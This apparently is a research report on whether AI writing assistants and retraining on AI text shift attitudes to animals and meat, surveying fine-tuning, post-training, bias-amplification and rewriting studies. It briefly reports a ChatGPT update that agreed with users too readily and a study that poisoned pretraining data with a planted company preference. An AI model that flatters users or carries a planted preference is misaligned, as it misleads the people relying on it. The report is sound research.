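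This route can preserve text that web crawling misses. The writer who began with "Factory farms torture pigs" may publish only the assistant's neutral revision, so a crawler can't collect her original, but the conversation contains both. The model can learn from her angry paragraph if the developer trains on her messages, but training on the assistant's replies teaches it to write the neutral version.

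Ratings work differently because they influence post-training without necessarily adding text about animals. If cooks mark down recipes that mention how the chicken lived, the model learns to leave that out, even if those cooks care about chickens and only wanted a recipe. Ratings can noticeably change a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model agree with people too readily, and later said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

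A writing assistant gets a similar signal each time someone accepts or deletes a suggestion. Writers sometimes accept a sentence only because they see nothing wrong with it. If a developer trains on accepted suggestions as though all of them were good, the next version might make that kind of suggestion more often.

Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on post-training, which relies mostly on newly generated data or on tasks the model performs. But models often produce that new data too, so the stance on animals in their output can carry over to the model being trained without ever appearing on the web.

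### Where text about animals and meat appears

Estimates for whole categories of sites give only a rough idea of how much AI text concerns animals. Here are the closest ones for the places where people mostly write about animals or meat.

| Kind of text | Closest evidence on AI text | Why it is only a rough guide |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | The 18 related sites with over 290,000 posts, found by He and Govindan | It shows that such sites exist, not what share of recipes they hold |
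| Farm and pet businesses | 27.5% of pages in the least central group (Visokay and colleagues) | The group includes every kind of small site |
| Animal charities and farming associations | 14.6% of pages on .org domains (Visokay and colleagues) | Most .org sites have nothing to do with animals |
| Government pages on farming and food | 5.8% of pages on .gov domains (Visokay and colleagues) | The figure covers all subjects |
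| Encyclopedias | 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia (Visokay and colleagues) | A few hundred very different domains share the group |

The least central group does include animal businesses. Visokay and colleagues list a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville among their examples of sites in the two lowest groups, but don't say whether either uses AI. The researchers He and Govindan found machine-written blogs about bird care that had no obvious way of making money.

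Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. Such papers often cover stories like a new pig farm or a slaughterhouse dispute, so the share could be higher for farming news than for news in general.

Forums are the largest gap in these estimates. Many social media sites block Common Crawl, and the 500-character minimum rules out most comments that appear alone on a page. He and Govindan cite earlier research that found AI text had grown sharply on Quora and the blogging site Medium but slowly on Reddit. A developer can also license a forum's posts directly, so posts the crawler misses can still end up in training data.

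AI text is probably more common in writing that takes eating animals for granted than in writing that argues about it. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, almost 80% of the machine-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of the others, and personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-dominated. A recipe site can earn advertising money from each new post about eggs, while someone who writes an essay about why she stopped eating them usually earns nothing from it and has more reason to use her own words.

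If that's right, most of the AI text about animals that reaches a corpus doesn't express opinions that an assistant changed. Co-written opinions are a smaller part, and none of the estimates above measure their share. The earlier example assumed that one in five texts about meat came from co-writing, which shifted the corpus average by 0.02. Those figures may therefore be too high for opinions that people form with an assistant, even though more than one in five pages now contains AI text.

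## Does a change in the text change what the next model says about animals?

In small experiments, changing the training text changed what models said about animals. Models trained on a hundred short passages about animals leaned further towards pro-welfare answers when the passages made moral claims, and leaned less when the passages hedged. But ordinary post-training can remove much of a stance a model learned from text. Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant's revisions to a text about animals change the next model's stance.

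### A hundred passages at a time

Brazilek and Dunn studied which features of writing about animals change a model's stance. They made 1,000 pairs of passages, with 100 pairs for each of ten features, such as hedging or emotion words. Both passages in a pair are about 140 characters long and cover the same topic, but only one has the feature. The topics for each feature range from fishing to slaughterhouse audits.

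One topic is an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. In the first passage of the moral vocabulary pair, people have a "moral duty" to get trapped animals out, because neglecting them is a form of cruelty. In the second, there is a "protocol" for getting them out, because leaving them there raises the risk of obstruction and contamination.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with moral vocabulary and another on the 100 without it, then did the same for the other features. They ran each comparison with five random seeds on two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which is roughly seven times larger. This produced 200 trained copies in all.

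They then tested each copy on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers that use nearly the same vocabulary. One answer reaches a pro-welfare conclusion, while the other acknowledges the concern for animals but might defer to current practice or leave the matter to individual choice. The researchers calculated the average log probability per token that the model assigned to each answer, without having it write anything, and subtracted the second answer's figure from the first's. A positive score means the pro-welfare answer is more probable per token. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 would mean its tokens are on average about twice as probable.

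The table gives the score after training on passages with a feature, minus the score after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
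| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, first-person writing, made no significant difference to either model.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. The moral vocabulary pair is consistent with this, although its two passages differ in more than vocabulary. One gives a moral reason for the rescue and the other gives a maintenance reason, so the model may have learned the reason rather than the words. This hardly matters for the loop, because an assistant that rewrites a sentence can easily change the reason as well as the words.

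A bigger problem is that two of the features measure almost the same thing. In the certainty pair, sensors have either "conclusively confirmed" an animal in the shaft or only suggested one. In the hedging pair, an animal is either in the shaft or "possibly" in it. If confident wording explains the effects, they should be similar in size and opposite in direction. On Llama they roughly are, but on Mistral hedging has a clear effect and certainty has almost none.

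The two sets of confident passages also had different effects on Llama, which scored 0.688 after one set and 0.805 after the other. That gap of 0.117 is nearly as large as the effect of hedging, so incidental differences between sets of passages may matter almost as much as hedging does. Repeating the training five times can't reveal this, because each repetition used the same passages and questions.

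### Where the models started

Before any of this training, both models gave the pro-welfare answer the higher probability on 48 of the 50 questions. Their average scores were 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well different kinds of text preserve an existing preference, and it provides little evidence about whether text can give a model a concern for animals that it lacks.

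Llama scored 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words and 0.485 after training on passages without them. Both scores are below its starting point, so the +0.171 for emotion words in the table is a smaller loss, not a gain. Moral vocabulary, however, raised Llama's score from 0.774 to 0.891.

Hedged passages lowered Llama's score to 0.663. They barely changed the score of Mistral, the larger model, which ended at 0.584. Matching passages without hedges raised Mistral's score to 0.680, so hedging mostly kept the text from strengthening Mistral's stance and did little to weaken it.

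A shift of this size may not change any answers either. If Llama's score on a question falls from 0.77 to 0.66, the pro-welfare answer is still more probable.

The wording of the answers may also explain part of the hedging result. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers tend to be slightly more declarative, while the others contain more concessions. Training on hedged passages could make concessive sentences more probable on every subject, which would lower the score without changing the model's stance on animals. Training another copy on hedged passages about an unrelated subject, such as plumbing, would show how much of the effect this explains, but the researchers report no such comparison.

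A model's preference between prepared answers also doesn't show what it would write, and people who use a writing assistant see only the text it produces. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that an untrained base model from the same family, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 10.2% on the version of ANIMA in which models write their own answers. Some of the difference is because base models are bad at answering questions.

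Brazilek works at CaML, and the paper advises people who write about animal welfare to assert positions. That is a good reason for researchers who don't share CaML's aims to repeat the experiment. Brazilek and Dunn have made this easier by publishing their passages, test questions and results. They also describe two methods they abandoned, including one that produced apparent effects.

### From hedged text to a weaker stance

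If assistants make writing about animals more hedged, later models trained on it may learn a weaker stance than they would have from the original drafts. This is an inference from two separate findings. Some assistants make arguments on other topics more neutral, and models trained on hedged passages about animals get lower pro-welfare scores than models trained on assertive ones.

The inference holds only if assistants also neutralise text about animals, and if hedging a moral opinion affects a model in the same way as hedging a fact. In the published hedging example, the doubt is about a fact: whether there is an animal in the shaft. Neutralising mostly introduces doubt about moral claims, as in "It may be wrong to keep a pig in the shed", rather than about facts, as in "There may be a pig in the shed". The effect would also have to survive in a corpus where these texts are a tiny share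 of the total, and then survive post-training.

Neutralising also changes several features at once. The revision of the invented paragraph that began "Factory farms torture pigs" removed moral language, emotion and certainty, and each of those changes should lower the score. But it also removed concrete detail, and passages with less concrete detail produced slightly higher scores in this experiment.

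The separate effects can't simply be added together. Based on the Llama results, losing the moral vocabulary should matter almost three times as much as losing the concrete detail, so the overall change would probably be towards a weaker stance. On Mistral, the two effects are about the same size.

The passages also leave out text that defends eating meat, so none of the ten features compares it with text that supports animal welfare. Hedging a sentence like "I eat meat every day and I'm done apologising for it" might weaken a pro-meat stance in the same way, but this experiment can't confirm that.

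A direct test would not need a large budget. Researchers could have an assistant revise a few thousand opinion pieces about farming, train one copy of a model on the originals and another on the revisions, and give both copies the same post-training. They could then ask both to help people write about meat.

### Evidence from real text

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used Wikipedia edits that volunteers had written for readers. The volunteers, called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, had made 125 edits that added sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as supermarkets and politicians. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of these edits and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. The first copy was better at predicting animal welfare text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 8.4, against 12.4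 for the second.

This shows that the edits can change a model's predictions, but a model can predict a sentence without favouring the view in it. Text about a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens should make similar promises easier for a model to predict, whatever its stance on cages. Brazilek and Dunn stopped using perplexity for this reason. In their data, the differences nearly disappeared once both passages in a pair used the same vocabulary about animals.

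In the abstract, the researchers call the test text "held-out", but according to the methods section, they tested each copy on the same two sets of text they used for training. If so, the improvement is less surprising. They also estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading commercial model. They base this estimate on a comparison of the sizes of entire pretraining corpora, but in this experiment the edits were all of the extra training text.

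Stronger evidence that text can change a model's opinions comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through standard post-training in English.

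The researchers asked each copy questions in Chinese about the country's leaders and institutions. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about the government than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The unscripted articles had a weaker effect even though they covered similar events. This suggests that a model's answers can depend on how its training text presents a subject as well as on the subject itself. That would have to be true for neutralised text about animals to weaken the next model's stance on them.

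Government scripts are an extreme case because many articles repeat the same message. Opinions about meat on the web conflict, so a change in their average wording would be a much weaker signal.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied corpora that had not been altered for the experiment. They classified samples of documents by their stance on eight policy issues, including migration and environmental protection, and compared the results with the stances of models trained on those corpora. The average correlation was very strong, at 0.88.

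The researchers point out that this doesn't show that the documents caused the models' stances. The pretraining corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. With only eight issues, it's hard to separate the influence of one corpus from whatever they all share. None of the issues was about animals.

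For animals, there is only a looser resemblance between text and models. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2024) describes an earlier analysis of Wikipedia, which found that writers mostly use "which" or "that" for animals, though "who" is relatively frequent for dogs and cats. The paper also reports speciesist bias in OpenAI's GPT models. The models could have learned this bias from text like Wikipedia's, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they did.

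### What post-training removes

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested what post-training does to a model's concern for animals. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 artificial documents promoting compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on the English questions in ANIMA. They then trained one copy of it on 5,000 examples of general assistant tasks, such as summarising and brainstorming, and another on 5,000 programming examples.

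The score fell to 35.7% after training on general tasks. After training on programming, it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score. In one test question, a farmer asked what to do about wild horses that were trampling his pasture. The copy trained on general tasks recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost. The copy trained on programming also suggested culling, but it discussed the ethics and mentioned fertility control.

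Some of this drop may not be specific to animals. The copy trained on general tasks also did worse on an English test of broader moral reasoning and on control questions, which check that a model doesn't show moral concern for things that couldn't plausibly feel anything. The researchers note that the general examples were of uneven quality, so training on them may have made the model worse overall.

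Some effect of the compassion documents seems to have remained, since 35.7% is higher than the 17% to 20% that Brazilek and Tidmarsh found for the base model after ordinary tuning alone. Those lower scores come from an earlier version of ANIMA, though, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh had already seen a similar loss. They trained one copy of a model on documents favouring animals and another on questions and answers with the same aim. On ANIMA, the first scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%. After 5,000 examples of ordinary tuning, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the advantage of the documents had gone. The second score had risen, which suggests that ANIMA partly rewards being good at answering questions.

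Those documents described competent institutions as already concerned about animals. They contained no explicit moral demands, yet they still produced the high initial score. So a text can shift a model's stance without the moral vocabulary that Brazilek and Dunn recommend, perhaps because it contains the claim that caring for animals leads to better results.

The experiments had conflicting results on reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that uses rewards. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that it didn't reduce compassion scores, but in the later study it reduced them even more than training on examples did. The type of post-training and its details evidently matter, and commercial developers use far more post-training than either study did.

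All of these studies come from CaML, but an independent experiment found the same kind of fading on a different subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* trained small models from scratch on text with a planted preference for one company over another. The base models clearly showed the preference. After instruction tuning, less than 15% of the strongest shift remained in the two largest models, although the tuning examples contained none of the planted text.

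But the effect of the Chinese state media lasted through post-training. The post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese, so it may have had little influence on those answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters too. They added their documents after instruction tuning, whereas another team added documents about well-behaved AI systems during pretraining and found that the effect persisted. Web posts about meat would also be added during pretraining, so CaML's experiments may underestimate how long the influence of such posts lasts.

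Post-training can also reinforce what a model learned earlier. Ceron and colleagues followed the model OLMo 3 through several stages of training and found that its political stances kept the same direction throughout. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining corpus, and the ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the first set of post-training examples. The stances may have lasted because the later examples leaned the same way.

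A stance on animals might not get that support if the post-training examples include many chicken recipes and hardly any answers that mention how the chickens lived.

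## What have studies of feedback between people and AI found?

Some studies of feedback between people and AI have found that a bias grows as it passes between them. Others have found that it shrinks or changes direction. The experiments with people stop before a second model learns from the people the first model influenced, and the retraining experiments don't include people. None of these studies is about animals.

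### Judging sad and happy faces

The clearest example of a growing bias comes from Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second at a time and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

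The researchers trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad.

Another 50 people did the task, first alone and then with the algorithm. In each of the 300 trials with the algorithm, they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. The main measure was their first answer, because a change there would mean they had learned the algorithm's bias and weren't just copying it. People answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when they worked alone, and 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad" when they worked with the algorithm. In the last of the six blocks of trials with the algorithm, the figure was 61.4%.

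For comparison, the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the algorithm. One group saw the original participants' answers and then judged new sets, and another group saw that group's answers.

| Share of "more sad" answers | Chain with an algorithm | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Algorithm or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
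| New participants, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants, seeing those answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The bias didn't grow significantly at any step of the chain with people only, partly because the people in the middle gave less biased answers than the algorithm. Another reason was that participants switched more often to answers they thought came from an AI. When they disagreed with an answer from the algorithm, they switched to it 32.7% of the time if they knew its source and 16.8% if they thought it came from a person. When they disagreed with an answer from a person, they switched to it 31.8% of the time if they thought it came from an AI and 11.3% if they knew its source.

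If the same is true of opinions, a writer may defer more to an assistant's suggestion about meat than her readers defer to the post she publishes under her own name.

### Why the algorithm exaggerated

The algorithm's bias came from its training data. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. When they changed 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", it had a bias of 3 percentage points towards "more sad". But when they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as more sad.

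This happens because the algorithm has to give one answer for each set. If nothing in the pictures predicts people's answers, always choosing "more sad" matches them 53% of the time, while choosing it at random 53% of the time matches them only 50.2% of the time. People's actual answers were correct 63% of the time, so the pictures predicted them only loosely, and the algorithm often did best by choosing the more common answer.

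A language model can do something similar when a text gives few clues about the writer's views. Suppose 60 in 100 comparable texts go on to defend eating meat. A model that picks continuations at random in those proportions will defend it about 60 times in 100, while one that always suggests the most likely continuation could defend it every time.

Whether a bias grows overall also depends on how much of it people adopt. In the faces experiment, the algorithm amplified the original participants' bias from 3.1 points to 15.3, about five times as large. The new participants moved by 6.4 points, which is about 42% of the algorithm's bias and about twice the original participants' bias. If the algorithm had learned from nearly correct answers and kept the bias at 3 points, new participants who adopted the same 42% would have moved by only 1.3 points, less than the original bias.

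People adopted much less of the algorithm's bias in another of the experiments, in which they estimated what share of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's estimates by only about 2 points. In a longer follow-up, their estimates shifted by about 5 points. People adopted more of the bias in the hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), where those working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

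Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. Each trial showed the pictures for only a second and a half, so people can pick up some of a model's bias without talking to it or writing anything. The researchers didn't test how long any of these effects lasted.

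### When the AI leans the other way

An AI biased in the opposite direction from people can reverse their bias. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people in total. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. Earlier research had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or with women.

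When participants judged faces alone, they gave men more of the traits stereotypically associated with men, and women more of those associated with women. They then judged new faces with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that followed the stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, while those that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, so that women received more of the traits associated with men than men did.

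The researchers report that recommendations had more influence when they followed the stereotypes. They measured influence by dividing the bias in participants' final choices by the bias in the recommendations. In the second experiment, this ratio was 0.46 for recommendations that followed the stereotypes and 0.29 for those that opposed them.

But this measure doesn't subtract the bias participants started with, so equal influence in both directions could produce the same gap. For example, if participants began at 0.085 on the same scale and both kinds of advice moved them by 0.375, they would end at 0.46 in one direction and 0.29 in the other. The gap was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when GPT-3.5 turned the recommended traits into short descriptions of each person. So this is weak evidence that an assistant would move people more easily towards the prevailing view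 of meat than away from it.

Some participants read neutral descriptions instead. When the researchers pushed GPT-3.5 to use the neutral traits word for word, participants' bias disappeared. When it could phrase them more freely, participants chose neutral traits less often and remained biased.

Participants in these experiments could see the recommendations while they chose. So, unlike the first answers in the faces experiment, their choices don't show whether they learned anything they would apply without the AI.

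### How mutual trust can produce false certainty

Qiu and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when people and an AI would convince one another of a false belief. The model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every agent takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. Agents who relied only on their own measurements would get closer to the truth over time, and their growing confidence would be justified.

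The people and the AI also learn from each other, but the people don't talk to one another. Each person tells the AI their estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports with what it already knows and announces the result. A trust weight determines how much of a report's stated confidence the recipient accepts. A weight of 1 means all of it, 0.1 means a tenth, and 0 means the recipient ignores the report. The AI gives each person a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI a weight of λ₂.

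Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent evidence. Suppose most of the people think the number is about 7. When the AI announces 7, each person takes this as new support, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They report more confidence in the next round, and the AI becomes more confident too.

The condition for this to get out of hand follows from tracking one unit of confidence. If each person reports one unit, the AI counts λ₁ units from each of N − 1 people, or (N − 1) × λ₁ in total. Each person then counts a fraction λ₂ of that total. The amount that comes back to each person is therefore:

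(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the number of people multiplied by the two trust weights is above 1, more confidence comes back than went out, and it keeps growing. With 100 people and one AI, trust weights of 0.1 put the result exactly at the threshold (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). Weights of 0.11 give 1.21, so the returning confidence grows by 21% each round. Weights of 0.09 give 0.81, so it fades.

Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements builds up at a steady rate. New measurements soon have almost no effect on the estimates, so the group can't correct the errors it made in the first few rounds. At or below the threshold of 1, the estimates approach the truth, although at exactly 1 the agents in the researchers' simulations became overconfident.

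Under the theorem, a group above the threshold has zero probability of settling on exactly the right number, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the error. If the true number is 7, a group that becomes certain of 7.01 has locked in a false belief that does little harm.

A model with millions of users also won't necessarily cross the threshold, even if the threshold is low for 100 people. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each member of a large group less weight, so a poll of 5 million strangers may sway someone less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI averaged people's views, the weights it gave them would add up to 1, and the formula would reduce to λ₂. False certainty would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

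The researchers extended the result to cases where people's levels of trust differ and change slowly. They left open how fact-checking, or knowledge an AI gains independently of people, would change the outcome.

### Does the theorem apply to moral questions?

The theorem fits some questions about animals better than others. Several inspectors could measure what share of a shed's hens have broken bones, each with a small error. Some philosophers think there is also a true answer to how much those broken bones matter, but nobody can measure it repeatedly and expect the errors to cancel out.

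Two people may also have the same facts about pigs and still give a pig's pain different weight, so their disagreement about meat isn't like a measurement error. People brought up in the same culture often share assumptions, so averaging their views wouldn't remove that culture's influence.

In the theorem, weak trust lets the group find the truth only because new measurements keep arriving. Moral questions offer no such measurements, so people might hold to their own convictions instead and could go on disagreeing indefinitely.

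The double counting could still happen. Someone who eats meat may become surer that it's acceptable because an assistant agrees with her, without considering that the assistant learned from people like her. This would make people more certain but might not change the average attitude. For example, the average could stay at +0.20 on the scale of concern for animals while everyone became harder to persuade.

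### A simulation with 100 language models

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which people's beliefs took the form of short sentences. The 100 simulated people and the authority they consulted were all copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. The topics came from posts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, a simulated person consulted the authority, which could see the group's beliefs, and then stated an updated view in under 10 words. Another model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

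The agents converged near either 0.1 or 0.9 on each of the four topics. Their average rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9 on the topic of whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier.

The instructions probably contributed to this, because they prohibited each agent from saying "it's a complex issue" and required it to take an unambiguous stance. That rules out many of the answers an ordinary assistant gives on a disputed question. Some agents still moved to hedged views, though how often varied by language model. The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation, whereas people who argue about meat may visit a farm or read the news.

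Other simulations show that results can depend heavily on which model the agents run on. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), groups of agents started out evenly divided between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Agents running on Llama mostly moved from the extremes towards mild agreement, unless they talked only to agents who shared their views. Agents running on Gemma stayed divided about 50/50 for all 100 rounds, no matter whom they talked to. A choice like this wouldn't normally change the results of a study of people so much, so none of these simulations can replace such a study.

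Agents built from the same model also share a training history. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents strongly tended to converge on the accepted scientific position. The researchers attributed this to shared training. A hundred copies of one model may therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with feedback.

When real people talk to a model, their views may settle before they become extreme. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked changes of stance by both people and models in long conversations. These changes became less frequent as the conversations went on, and declined faster among the people than among the models. From turn 21, both mostly kept their positions. The study only covers changes within single conversations, and someone who talks to an assistant every day might start changing their views again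 in the next one.

### What 838,000 conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They examined whether people's messages became less varied over time, and whether any decline in variety sped up when the site switched to a newer model.

The researchers used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure is how much of the tree lies between pairs of concepts from users' messages. Messages about pig farming, prayer and gun laws would score higher than messages about only pig and chicken farming. The researchers focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

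On these value-laden concepts, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues considered whether users had moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but thought this wouldn't explain the difference on value-laden subjects.

The results were more consistent around the three dates when the site switched versions. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards after each switch. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences between them, such as language. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

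Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. They hypothesize that a new version reduces diversity by repeating users' views back to them. It might also be better at certain tasks, so that people use it for those more often.

Lower diversity is also weak evidence about the average attitude. "Factory farming is cruel" and "factory farming isn't cruel" contain nearly the same concepts, so if every user switched from the first opinion to the second, average concern for animals would fall sharply while the diversity score barely changed. People could also talk about fewer moral subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

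### Repeated rewriting

A text can go through several models without anyone retraining them. One assistant might polish a farmer's post, another summarise it for a newsletter, and a third turn the newsletter into an article. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose some of the variety in the original text. Repeated rewriting by an unchanged model doesn't necessarily reduce variety and may increase it.

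Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models pass texts along a chain, each producing its own version of the text it received. Biases too small to notice in one version could add up, moving texts towards an "attractor", a state that texts tend to approach from different starting points. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. An angry post about slaughterhouses might therefore become less angry sooner than it became shorter, though the strength and direction of the pull also depended on the model and its instructions.

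Rewriting can also make a text sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models rewrite texts five times in a row and used another model to judge how the texts' certainty had changed. The distortion accumulated under every condition tested. The share of texts that kept their original level of certainty kept falling with a version of Claude 4.5 but stayed about the same with GPT-5.4-nano.

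This could partly offset the effect of the neutralising described earlier. A rewritten post might state more firmly that sows can't turn round in their crates but drop the claim that keeping them there is wrong. Those two changes had opposite effects on the smaller model in Brazilek and Dunn's experiment.

AI rewriting can change which side a text takes, sometimes more often in one direction than the other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared human-written texts on abortion with rewritten versions. In one set of results, according to a classifier, 16.6% of the texts against abortion switched to being in favour, while 1.7% switched the other way.

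If a collection began with 50 texts on each side, one rewrite at those rates would leave about 57 in favour and 43 against, and five rewrites would leave about 76 in favour. In practice the rate would probably fall, since texts with a less clear position are likely to switch first. Some of the apparent switches may also be the classifier's mistakes. But the example shows that a collection can shift substantially even if most texts keep their position in each rewrite.

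Mildly expressed opinions may be the most likely to be misread. In *Stance Drift* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote 20 arguments for each of five stances on abandoning the use of AI, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. People misidentified the intended stance of all 20 arguments meant to express ordinary agreement, but of none meant to express strong agreement. They also recognised the intended stance of all 20 arguments expressing ordinary disagreement, but a language model assigned a different stance to each of those.

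This result comes from one proposition and one model. If it holds for meat, "eating animals is wrong" should be preserved better than "eating animals is fine if they had a decent life". The second view is closer to what many assistants express, and a system that later summarises or classifies the text might misrepresent that view even if the assistant conveyed it correctly.

### Retraining on a model's own text

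When developers train new models on text from earlier ones, biases can grow over several generations. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested this with short biographies, measuring the gap between men and women in how well a model identified their occupations. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 when models were repeatedly trained on human-written text, but generally grew, reaching about 14 to 20, when they were trained on model-generated text, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increase. The gap widened before the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell much, so a developer who watched only those scores could miss it.

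*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the political lean of the original data. The researchers trained models on tweets by US senators, varying the mix of left-wing and right-wing tweets, and tracked the lean of the models' output over several generations. If the original tweets were extremely left-wing or right-wing, the lean became weaker, and it changed most for the most extreme collections. A moderate lean to the left became stronger, while a moderate lean to the right turned into a lean to the left.

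A pull towards a single point on the left would produce all of these results, even though they look contradictory. In an invented example on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the model's output moves half the remaining distance to −0.40 in each generation.

| Original lean | After one generation | Effect on the lean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | −0.65 | Weaker |
| −0.20 | −0.30 | Stronger |
| +0.20 | −0.10 | Reversed |
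| +0.90 | +0.25 | Weaker |

The same rule applies in every row, but whether the lean grows or shrinks depends on which side of −0.40 the text started and how far away it was. After enough generations, all four collections would end up near −0.40. An experiment with only one starting point could correctly show amplification or dampening in that case, but the result might not hold for other starting points.

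If attitudes to animals behave the same way, the important unknown is which position models pull opinions towards. A model that pulls towards modest concern for animals would raise average concern in a population that starts below that level and lower it in one that starts above it. The retraining experiments can't show what that position is for meat, and in a real feedback loop people could shift it, because they choose which suggestions to keep and continue to write their own text.

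## Does the loop amplify or dampen attitudes to animals?

The loop could do either, depending mainly on whether each new model exaggerates or mutes the average opinion in its training text. Nobody has measured this for text about animals. Studies of other subjects mostly find exaggeration, though models sometimes exaggerate the minority's view. A stance that developers set in post-training could shift people's opinions more than the loop does.

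### Two equations for the loop

The model below is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has fitted it to data. It uses the scale from −1 to +1, with 0 for a person or text that takes neither side. People's average attitude is h, and the assistant's stance is m. One model generation later, they become:

h′ = h + e(m − h)

m′ = s[h + qk(m − h)]

In the first equation, people's opinions move a fraction e of the way towards the assistant's. The square brackets in the second equation contain the average opinion in the next training corpus. People write a share q of that corpus with the assistant, which moves the opinion expressed in the text a fraction k of the way from their own view to the assistant's. The next model's stance is the corpus average multiplied by s, so it matches the average when s is 1, exaggerates it when s is above 1, and mutes it when s is below 1.

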